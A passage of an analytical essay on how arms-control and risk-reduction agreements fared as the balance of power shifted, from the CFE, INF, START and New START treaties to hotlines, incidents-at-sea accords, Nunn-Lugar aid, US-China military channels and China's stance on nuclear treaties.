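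| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance | Soviet share |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,150 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,175 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The Soviet Union had to make the largest cuts, much larger than NATO's. It declared about 20,700 tanks in the treaty area and had to remove more than a third of them. It had already moved thousands of others east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. Gorbachev gave up less by signing than the size of these cuts suggests, because the communist governments of eastern Europe had fallen in 1989 and Soviet troops were already leaving Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

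### START I

START I, signed on 31 July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on missiles. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271, so each had to give up a little over 40%. The Soviet Union made one large additional concession by agreeing to halve its force of 308 heavy ICBMs, the missiles that most worried American planners.

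START I kept SALT's satellite monitoring and added twelve kinds of on-site inspection. In some of these, inspectors looked at the front end of a missile to check how many warheads it carried. The two sides also exchanged detailed data on their forces, notified each other of movements, and shared the radio signals from missile tests. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American aid helped pay for the cuts. Both sides met the limits by December 2001, and the treaty ran its full fifteen years.

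### How much decline explains

Soviet decline explains the CFE Treaty better than it explains the INF Treaty or START I. Soldiers and conventional weapons took up most of the Soviet military budget, and Gorbachev had begun cutting them before there was a treaty. Decline explains the INF Treaty less well, because the banned missiles cost little compared with the army, and the CIA estimated that Soviet military spending kept rising until 1988. START I looks more like an agreement between equals, since the two arsenals were similar in size and shrank by similar proportions.

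Soviet economic growth was already slow when the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks in 1983, so decline alone cannot explain why Moscow accepted in 1987 what it had refused before Gorbachev.

Gorbachev's beliefs help fill this gap. Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* describes his "inner moral repugnance" towards nuclear weapons. Gorbachev recalled that new Politburo members he assigned to nuclear matters were shocked when they had to sign the documents themselves. He gave this account later and had a reputation to protect, but it fits his willingness to go beyond what the Americans had first asked for. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 probably strengthened his views.

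Fear of nuclear war alone is a weaker explanation, because earlier leaders were afraid too. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union in 1983, had ordered his spies to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, yet his government left the INF talks. Gorbachev negotiated with the Americans out of the same fear that had made Andropov distrust them.

The American deployments gave NATO missiles to bargain with. Soviet leaders feared that Pershing IIs could hit command centres within minutes of launch. In October 1986 Gromyko told the Politburo that deploying the SS-20 had been a major error in Soviet policy towards Europe, according to a Der Spiegel account reproduced in National Review's *Heh. From Der Spiegel*. At the same meeting Gorbachev argued for concessions on medium-range missiles because the arms race was overloading the economy. But the Soviets had first responded to the deployments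 by walking out of the talks, and the two sides did not sign a treaty for another four years.

Decline probably made some Soviet retreat hard to avoid, but Gorbachev's beliefs explain how far it went and why it took the form of treaties. The Soviet Union could have saved money by quietly building less, without letting foreign inspectors into its factories. The case therefore only partly supports the decline hypothesis. Nuclear weapons also made it close to suicidal for the Soviet Union to fight before it grew weaker, which is the usual alternative for a declining power.

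### Russia's recovery and the CFE Treaty

The CFE ceilings were equal only while NATO and the Warsaw Pact both existed. The Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December, leaving Russia with a quota of 6,400 tanks in Europe. Three former Pact members joined NATO in 1999 and more followed in 2004. NATO members could then keep more than three times as many tanks as Russia, although they kept far fewer than the treaty allowed.

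The parties loosened the CFE treaty's limits on Russia's northern and southern flanks in 1996, and in 1999 they signed an adapted treaty that replaced the alliance ceilings with national ones. But NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Meanwhile, the Russian economy, which had shrunk drastically in the 1990s, was growing by about 7% a year. In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data and accepting inspections. It blamed NATO's enlargement, NATO members' failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and American plans for bases and missile defences in eastern Europe.

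Edelman, writing for CSBA, concedes that some of these grievances had an arguable basis but thinks Russia was more interested in having them than in settling them. He also notes that the treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia withdrew completely on 7 November 2023, again citing NATO's enlargement, and NATO members suspended their own participation.

As Gates had feared, a recovering Russia had repudiated terms from its period of weakness. But the terms it rejected in 2007 were worse for it than those Gorbachev had accepted, because its position had deteriorated so much after he signed. Recovery gave Russia the confidence to act on an existing grievance. Recovery does not explain the final withdrawal, which came while Russia was losing large numbers of tanks in Ukraine and removed limits it had not observed for sixteen years.

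This suggests a problem with writing equality into a treaty as a fixed number. A limit that is equal at signing may become a mark of inferiority for one side if it loses its allies. The interwar naval treaties had the opposite problem, since Japan objected to a ratio that was unequal from the start.

### The INF Treaty and Chinese missiles

The INF Treaty had eliminated both superpowers' missiles in the banned class, but it did not bind Russia's neighbours. China, Pakistan and others were building medium-range missiles. In 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, complained about the treaty to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld. When Ivanov told Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, in 2007 that Russia wanted such missiles in the south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China, Gates replied that Russia was on its own.

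That year Putin complained publicly that other countries were free to develop weapons that Russia could not have. Russia and the United States jointly asked other states at the United Nations to join the ban, but none did. According to Edelman, Russia then decided around 2008 to develop missiles in the banned range instead of leaving the treaty. One was the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile.

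Violating the INF Treaty secretly let Russia escape its limit while the United States was still observing it. If Russia had withdrawn openly, the United States would have been free to put medium-range missiles back in Europe. Perkovich argues that when the balance changes and an agreement comes to favour one party, the other will be tempted to cheat or leave, and suggests that Russia may have seen the treaty this way. This motive is plausible, but Russia has never admitted the violation. It said the 9M729's range was below 500 kilometres and accused the United States of violations of its own, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

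In 2014 the United States made public its accusation that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, and on 2 August 2019 it withdrew. It gave the violation as its legal reason, and its NATO allies agreed that Russia was in breach. But China's missiles had also made the treaty less useful to Washington. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. Under the treaty, the United States could respond only with missiles on ships and aircraft. The day after the withdrawal, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to deploy medium-range missiles in Asia.

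China was probably not the main cause of the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty, since American officials had tried for more than five years to bring Russia back into compliance. But China did make leaving more attractive than continuing to press Russia. Russia said it would not be the first to deploy missiles in the range the treaty had banned, then dropped that pledge in August 2025. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that American missiles in that range were near deployment (DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*).

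The INF Treaty had no mechanism for responding to an outside power's buildup except withdrawal on six months' notice. The naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 were better designed for this, since their escalator clauses let the parties raise their limits together when an outsider built too much.

### New START and a third nuclear power

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Russia had already suspended the CFE Treaty, but it accepted equal limits on long-range nuclear weapons, where it still had parity. In early 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years without conditions. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that President Joe Biden had given away leverage for future talks.

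In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended New START. Putin said the United States could not expect to inspect Russian nuclear bases while trying to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia. He promised to respect the numerical limits anyway, and American assessments suggest that Russia largely did, even without inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that they also had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits.

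In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same (Liang, 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered.

American officials gave China as their main reason for letting the limits lapse. The day before they expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was "impossible" without China (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). He later wrote that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). DiNanno said a treaty with only one nuclear power was now "simply inappropriate". He also objected that New START did not cover Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons or its new nuclear-powered missile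 and torpedo.

The problem of the third power is partly arithmetic. Suppose the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia wants at least as many as the United States. If A, R and C are the American, Russian and Chinese totals, these demands are

A ≥ R + C and R ≥ A.

The United States can match Russia and China combined while Russia matches the United States only if China has no warheads. If Russia has 1,550 and China 600, the United States needs 2,150. Russia then wants 2,150 too, which raises the American requirement to 2,750, and so on. When China's arsenal was small, Washington could treat equality with Russia as enough. As that arsenal grew, a treaty based on equality with Russia became less attractive to the United States, even though nothing had changed between the two parties.

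The United States need not make the demand in this example, however, because a country can deter two rivals without matching their combined arsenals if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Perkovich adds that supporters of a larger American force have no plausible plan to stop Russia and China from responding to it.

There are also reasons to doubt that China made the expiry unavoidable. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. The one-year pledge Putin offered would have constrained the United States only briefly, although it included no verification. DiNanno accused China of using American and Russian restraint as an opportunity to expand its arsenal. The timing of China's buildup is consistent with that accusation, but Perkovich thinks China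 is building partly so that its weapons could survive an American attack. If he is right, lower American limits would have reduced the pressure on Beijing to build.

### Nuclear limits since February 2026

Russian and American negotiators discussed future arms control in Abu Dhabi in the week New START expired. Axios reported that they had considered informally observing its limits for six months. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the arms control discussions but said an informal extension was hard to imagine, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. On 11 February the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them.

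The United States has made no matching promise. In July, Gennady Gatilov, a Russian envoy in Geneva, said Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads but had confirmed it was ready to put stored ones back on missiles, as Mamrov (2026) reported for the Russian broadcaster Vesti. In late September, Peskov said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). Three weeks later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with the United States (RIA Novosti, 2026).

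On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, with more than 600 warheads compared with about 3,700 for the United States and 4,600 for Russia.

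In *The 700 Club* (2026), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis proposes counting missiles and bombers instead, because the three forces are closer in size on that measure. Each country would pledge to stay at or below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for as long as the other two did. The countries could count them by satellite. When Russia and the United States last exchanged figures, in September 2022, Russia had 540 and the United States had 659. Lewis estimates that China had about 492 in 2025, or would have 642 if it filled all its silos.

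The pledge would not require any country to dismantle anything, which removes the usual Chinese objection. But it would not limit warheads, so China could continue to approach parity, and the United States and Russia could load more warheads onto their existing missiles. The pledge would also become harder to keep if China went on building, because China would be only 58 launchers below the limit once its existing silos were full.

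## Hotlines, incident agreements and nuclear safety aid

When New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia no longer had any agreed limit on their nuclear forces. A 1988 agreement still required them to warn each other before launching a long-range missile. It had outlasted the Soviet collapse, Russia's recovery and four years of war in Ukraine. Several other agreements that don't limit either side's forces have lasted even longer. One explanation is that they give neither side an advantage, so neither has a reason to leave when the balance of power changes. The record only partly supports this, because some similar cooperation has broken down.

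### What Washington and Moscow agreed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy had to choose between two contradictory letters. The United States proposed a direct link that December, and Moscow unexpectedly accepted in April 1963 (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June, and a teletype line for emergencies opened at the end of August. Kennedy (1963) said its purpose was to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

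The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline. Seven months later, the Soviet Union refused an American offer to freeze both arsenals. The balance had hardly changed in the meantime, so this is good evidence that a weaker power may accept a hotline when it will not accept a cap on weapons.

The next two agreements came out of the SALT years, when the Soviet Union was approaching parity. Both sides first sought an advantage in the talks on accidents. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum research institute, reports that the Soviets wanted joint action against attacks by third countries and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans preferred a duty to notify. The accidents agreement of September 1971 kept the notifications and dropped the restrictions. Each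 side must tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation, and about signs of interference with its warning systems. It must also give notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory towards the other.

The agreement on incidents at sea followed a change in naval power. A book review published by Air University notes that nobody challenged American dominance at sea in the 1950s. The Soviet Union then built an ocean-going fleet, whose crews bumped American ships, shone lights at their bridges and disrupted their exercises. American crews did similar things. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. Two months later a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low near the aircraft carrier Essex, off Norway. The Soviet Union accepted the proposal in late 1970, and the two navies' leaders signed the agreement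 in May 1972.

The 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement required crews to avoid collisions, mock attacks and interference with the other side's formations. They also had to use agreed signals and warn of dangerous activities three to five days ahead. The navies would report incidents directly to each other and meet every year to review them. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans insisted on general rules of conduct. Russian officials were still raising the matter in 2016 and 2017, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

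In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, where translators and specialists would exchange the notices that various agreements required. The launch agreement of May 1988 requires at least 24 hours' notice, sent through the centres, of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and area of impact. Unlike the 1971 agreement, it applies regardless of the missile's direction.

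| Agreement | Balance at signing | Main duty | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | American nuclear dominance | Keep an emergency line between leaders | In operation |
| Accidents, 1971 | Near parity in nuclear forces | Report nuclear accidents and unexplained warning signals | In force |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Near parity in nuclear forces, Soviet navy growing | Follow rules of conduct and review incidents | In force |
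| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Nuclear parity, Soviet economy in decline | Staff a centre to exchange notices | In operation |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Nuclear parity, Soviet economy in decline | Give 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | In force |

The parties cited accidents, misunderstandings and the short time that missiles would leave for a decision as their reasons, and hardly mentioned relative strength. No clause in these agreements depended on either side having a particular number of ships or warheads, so nothing had to be renegotiated when the numbers changed.

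### Whether the agreements worked

The leaders used the hotline most during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. President Johnson used it to assure Moscow that he too wanted a ceasefire. But on 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action unless Israel stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had by then taken the ground it wanted.

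The line was also a quick way to deliver threats. Henry Kissinger wrote that he used it in 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan, and Jimmy Carter used it to denounce the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) concludes that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis and loses much of its value if ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it. Miller thinks of it as insurance, although nobody can show that it has prevented a war. The line has operated continuously since 1963, and Barack Obama used it in 2016 to protest about Russian interference in the American election, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*.

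The evidence for the agreement on incidents at sea is better. Pedrozo (2012), a former US Navy lawyer, reports that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. The general thaw of the early 1970s and the American withdrawal from Vietnam may explain some of that fall. The annual reviews are a more direct test because they continued after the thaw ended.

In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet crews of repeatedly violating the Incidents at Sea Agreement near the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Navy leaders considered postponing that year's review of the agreement. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to complain about violations, and that postponing it would let Moscow claim that the United States had breached the agreement. The American delegation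 went to Moscow in May but declined the usual excursions. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". He had little reason to flatter it, since he was a critic of the Soviet Union and had inherited the agreement. He said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, the Soviets stopped it. The Americans had in turn changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers.

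Compliance has been less consistent since Russia's recovery. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft made several low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within fifty feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. The navies also held no reviews in 2014, the year Washington suspended all military engagements with Russia over Crimea. The pandemic prevented reviews in 2020. The navies met again in 2021, according to the U.S. Navy.

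Alberque and colleagues find no reported disruption to the launch notices since 1988, though the details are confidential, so this rests mostly on the absence of complaints. Russia said in October 2023 that it was still sending notices after suspending New START, and it warned Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. It had more reason to make sure that American officers did not mistake the launch for an attack on NATO than to keep its rival guessing.

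### The early-warning centre that never opened

A more ambitious plan for sharing information failed. In 1995 Russian officers briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Russia's warning system had decayed since the Soviet collapse, which made a false alarm more dangerous for both countries. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would exchange data from both countries' warning systems around the clock. A second agreement that December would have extended launch notices to many shorter-range missiles and to space rockets.

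The centre never opened. The new George W. Bush administration cared more about missile defence, and the two sides could not agree on funding, taxes or who would be liable for accidents. Russia then refused to carry out the December agreement while American missile defence work with NATO continued. The Obama administration tried again, but the effort ended after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

Neither agreement would have removed any weapons, but Russia had promoted the sharing of missile data partly to weaken the American case for missile defences, where the United States was far ahead and extending its lead. Once each side connected the centre to the dispute over missile defences, the centre became vulnerable to the same change in relative capability that ended the ABM Treaty. The 1988 agreement, which required only a short message before a launch, continued unchanged.

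### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States developed these locks around 1960, when members of Congress found American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe guarded by only one American sentry. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons stationed there.

American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill as many Americans as an ordered one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech, and American scientists discussed it with Soviet colleagues without sharing the designs.

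In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and withheld it from others. He compares US dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Russia after the Cold War, and Pakistan around the turn of the century. The United States often had good reason to want the other country's weapons to be safer, but in Ding's account, how much it could share also depended on the technology.

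The early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough that the basic idea alone was useful. Later locks were integrated with the warhead's inner workings, so experts cannot explain in a speech how to install them, and working on them together could reveal how each country designs its weapons. Ding argues that cooperation on complex systems therefore requires scientists who already know each other and have learned what they can safely discuss.

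American and Russian weapons laboratories built such relationships in the 1990s, and the United States later helped Russia with more complex safety and security technology. Exchanges with Chinese laboratories began in the same decade but ended amid accusations of Chinese spying, and the United States did not share the locks. After September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan about $100 million in nuclear security help, including training and equipment, but no advanced locks. Pakistani officials had reason to worry that an American device might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

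The balance of power does not explain these decisions well. The United States shared the idea of the locks with its strongest rival, which was catching up, and withheld the technology from a much weaker China. But four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. The killing of protesters at Tiananmen in 1989 had damaged relations with Beijing, and the spying scandal would have made almost any technical exchange hard to defend in Congress.

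Safety technology can also confer a military advantage. A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons can send them to more units or keep them at higher readiness without losing control of them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly warns that help making Chinese AI systems safer might also make them more capable. It suggests that risk-management protocols and incident reports may be safer subjects for cooperation than technical work. It also concludes, much as Ding does, that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later.

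Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China was eager to learn about nuclear safety and security when the United States led in every part of the field. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit organisation. NTI brought experts from both countries to the centre in July 2026 to continue discussions.

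### Nunn-Lugar aid to Russia

The largest programme of nuclear safety aid began as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Its weapons were spread over several republics that would soon be independent, and it could barely pay their guards. In November 1991 Congress passed a bill by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help transport, store and destroy Soviet weapons. American officials feared that warheads or nuclear material would reach other governments or terrorists. Russia's government needed the money and shared some of these fears.

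Over the next two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads. It also paid to destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 ballistic missile submarines, and to improve security at warhead storage sites. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

These figures count work the programme helped with, some of which would have happened anyway because START I already required deep cuts and many of the weapons were old. The aid made the cuts quicker and safer. Its effect on theft is harder to judge, because thefts it prevented can't be counted.

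Nunn-Lugar was much more intrusive than a hotline, although it did not cap Russia's forces. American officials and contractors visited sensitive sites to check how Russia was spending the money. Russia was desperate when it accepted these visits and an agreement that gave the United States broad protection from liability if something went wrong during the work.

In October 2012 Russia announced it would not renew the agreement when it expired in June 2013. The Foreign Ministry said the terms were out of date and Russia could now pay for the work itself. Russian officials also objected to the liability rules and worried about exposing secrets. In 2013 the two governments signed a narrower arrangement that allowed some work on securing nuclear material, but the Pentagon stopped helping to dismantle Russian missiles and bombers. In December 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russia told the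 United States it would no longer accept most of the remaining help.

Nunn-Lugar is the clearest case here of a power shift ending cooperation. The Russian economy had recovered, and the government no longer needed to tolerate foreigners at its weapons sites in return for money. Russia's decision to end the program came more than a year before the seizure of Crimea, so that crisis cannot have caused it. Domestic politics may have contributed, because Putin had returned to the presidency in May 2012 and was restricting American influence more broadly. That autumn his government also expelled USAID, the American development agency.

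### American and Chinese military channels

American and Chinese forces began to meet more often at sea in the 1990s, as China built up its navy and pressed its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It obliges them to hold an annual meeting, with working groups and special meetings as needed, but sets no rules for ships or aircraft. China had resisted a copy of the Soviet-American agreement, saying it would imply that the two countries were enemies.

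The agreement failed its first serious test. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, a retired admiral with good contacts in the Chinese military, spent hours trying to find a senior officer who would take his call. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days.

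In 2008 the American and Chinese militaries added a secure defence telephone link. Either side has to ask for a call 48 hours ahead, except in an emergency. In 2014 and 2015 they agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air, similar to the Soviet-American ones. But China refused to apply them in waters it claims as its own, where many of the dangerous encounters take place.

China cut off defence contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

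Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to restore military contacts at their summit in November 2023. The two militaries held a call that December and resumed their policy talks and maritime meetings in 2024. A working group on crisis communications met that October. Contacts were not fully restored, however, and in May 2026 Alberque and colleagues recommended that the governments revive the working group.

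The large growth in China's power between 1998 and 2023 does not explain why its officials sometimes left American calls unanswered. They failed to answer in 2001, when their navy was weak, and again in 2023, when it had more ships than the US Navy. They also agreed to more channels as China grew stronger, and in 2019 they used the telephone link on their own initiative for the first time. The interruptions of 2022 and 2023 followed political quarrels. The Pentagon's reports to Congress say Beijing uses military contacts to reward or punish Washington, and the public reasons China gave in 2023 fit that description.

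### Why some of these agreements last

Risk reduction can give one side an advantage. Alberque and colleagues describe a Chinese worry that making encounters safer would encourage the United States to take more risks in East Asia. American ships and aircraft operate close to the Chinese coast, while Chinese ones rarely come near California. If close encounters are dangerous, the Americans have a reason to stay away, and a good incident agreement would weaken that reason.

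The same logic applies to the accident case in the earlier worked example, where only the fear of a serious accident kept the losing side from racing. Safety measures that reduce the danger can therefore also remove a restraint on racing, which helps to explain why a weaker power might reject an offer that looks harmless to the stronger one.

Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, favour informal agreements that restrain risky behaviour instead of weapons, because China refuses limits on its nuclear forces. They acknowledge that research suggests informal institutions constrain powerful states less than treaties do, and that somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as responsible. If the United States and its allies write the rules, China may suspect that the rules serve American interests.

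Some American specialists also have doubts. Pedrozo opposed an incidents agreement with China, arguing that existing international rules for avoiding collisions were enough and that a Cold War agreement would set the wrong tone. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, a summary of his case, also contrasts China's fleet with the Soviet navy, which operated worldwide. On that view, a rival must be strong enough to deserve such an agreement. The Soviet-American agreement came only after the Soviet navy had grown, so a power shift helped to create it.

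An agreement is more likely to keep working if it requires little of either side. Sending a notice before a missile test takes almost no effort and reveals little, since the other side's satellites will probably detect the launch anyway. The joint warning centre and Nunn-Lugar both required money, legal protection and foreign staff in sensitive places, and both failed when one side was no longer willing to meet those requirements. But modest requirements don't guarantee that an agreement will keep working. The US-China maritime agreement requires little more than an annual meeting, which China has refused to hold several times.

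Perhaps governments suspend meetings and calls more readily than launch notices because they gain more by doing so. Cancelling a meeting or refusing a call is a visible protest that does the government little harm and is easy to reverse. Washington did much the same to Moscow in 2014. gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) reported that the two countries' senior military channel stayed closed from autumn 2021 until they agreed to restore it in February 2026. Stopping launch notices is a poor form of protest because staff exchange them confidentially and the sender also suffers if its rival misreads a launch. The channel that Washington and Beijing were planning for serious AI incidents could follow either pattern, depending on whether it relies on routine notices or on a senior official agreeing to take a call.

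Political quarrels have interrupted these arrangements more often than changes in capability have. Most of the interruptions ended within a few years, whereas the joint warning centre and Nunn-Lugar were never revived. The two causes are hard to separate in China's case. The 2022 quarrel was about Taiwan, and China could respond with large military exercises around the island because its forces had grown greatly since the 1990s.

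## China and nuclear agreements since 1963

Political quarrels explain most of the interruptions in China's military contacts with the United States, but its decisions about nuclear treaties have followed its capability more closely. China denounced the first test ban in 1963 and exploded its own bomb the next year. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) only in 1992 and signed a complete test ban in 1996, after finishing a series of tests. It has never accepted a limit on the number of its weapons.

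### The test ban of 1963

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three had already tested many bombs and could continue testing underground. China had tested none, but its foreign minister had announced in 1958 that it would build atomic bombs. The treaty would have hindered China just as it was about to succeed, because testing a first bomb underground, though possible, was harder. China did not conduct an underground test until 1969.

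Beijing replied on 31 July by calling for the destruction of all nuclear weapons and a conference of the world's heads of government to discuss it, according to *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Like the Soviet proposal of 1946, this would have required the most from countries that already had bombs.

In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China with nuclear weapons but, according to Beijing, cancelled the agreement two years later. Time's *The Nonsigners* reported a Chinese charge that Moscow now wanted to share a nuclear monopoly with Washington and "lord it over the socialist camp". Peking Radio called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot". NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported that the State Department dismissed the accusation of collusion as propaganda. The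 accusation was closer to the truth than the denial, because American officials hoped that the treaty would hold China back and explored military action against the Chinese programme, including joint action with the Soviet Union.

Refusing to sign left China more isolated. The State Department expected more than 100 countries to join the treaty, and China had already fallen out with its only nuclear-armed ally. After the first Chinese test, on 16 October 1964, the Chinese government (1964) said that American nuclear threats had forced it to develop the bomb, and repeated that the 1963 treaty was "a big fraud". This fear was probably sincere, since American leaders had hinted at using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War.

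### The non-proliferation regime as collusion

The Chinese test gave Washington and Moscow another reason to work together. Scheinman (2021) argues that it led the Johnson administration to turn from sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies to negotiating a worldwide treaty against their spread. The main obstacle was the Multilateral Force, a planned nuclear-armed NATO fleet that Moscow feared would bring West Germany closer to the bomb. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the two governments settled the problem between themselves from 1964 to 1966. The treaty, known as the NPT, followed in 1968 and recognised only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Club* notes that China was one of them.

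*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines two older explanations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would eventually disarm. In the other, it is a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. In the paper's model, neither explanation is enough alone. Most countries prefer a world with few nuclear powers, so they comply as long as they expect their neighbours to. A few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them, which they can do to a few countries but not to dozens.

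The superpowers also had to work together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If Washington punished a country for seeking the bomb, Moscow could win a new client by protecting it, so each would give up such gains only if the other did too. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and left other states to bear the burden. They argue that a treaty was possible in the 1950s, but that both superpowers at the time saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed their minds after France became a difficult ally for Washington and China became one for Moscow.

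The theory predicts that a country outside the leading group will face pressure from two rivals it might otherwise have played off against each other. Such a country has a strong reason to acquire the capability before the leaders agree to stop it, and once it succeeds, it benefits from keeping others from acquiring it. China's position changed in this way. Hinman's *Call for nuclear test ban treaty* reports that in 1996 it was India that objected to a test ban, because the nuclear powers would not commit to a timetable for destroying their weapons. India tested bombs two years later, and China condemned it.

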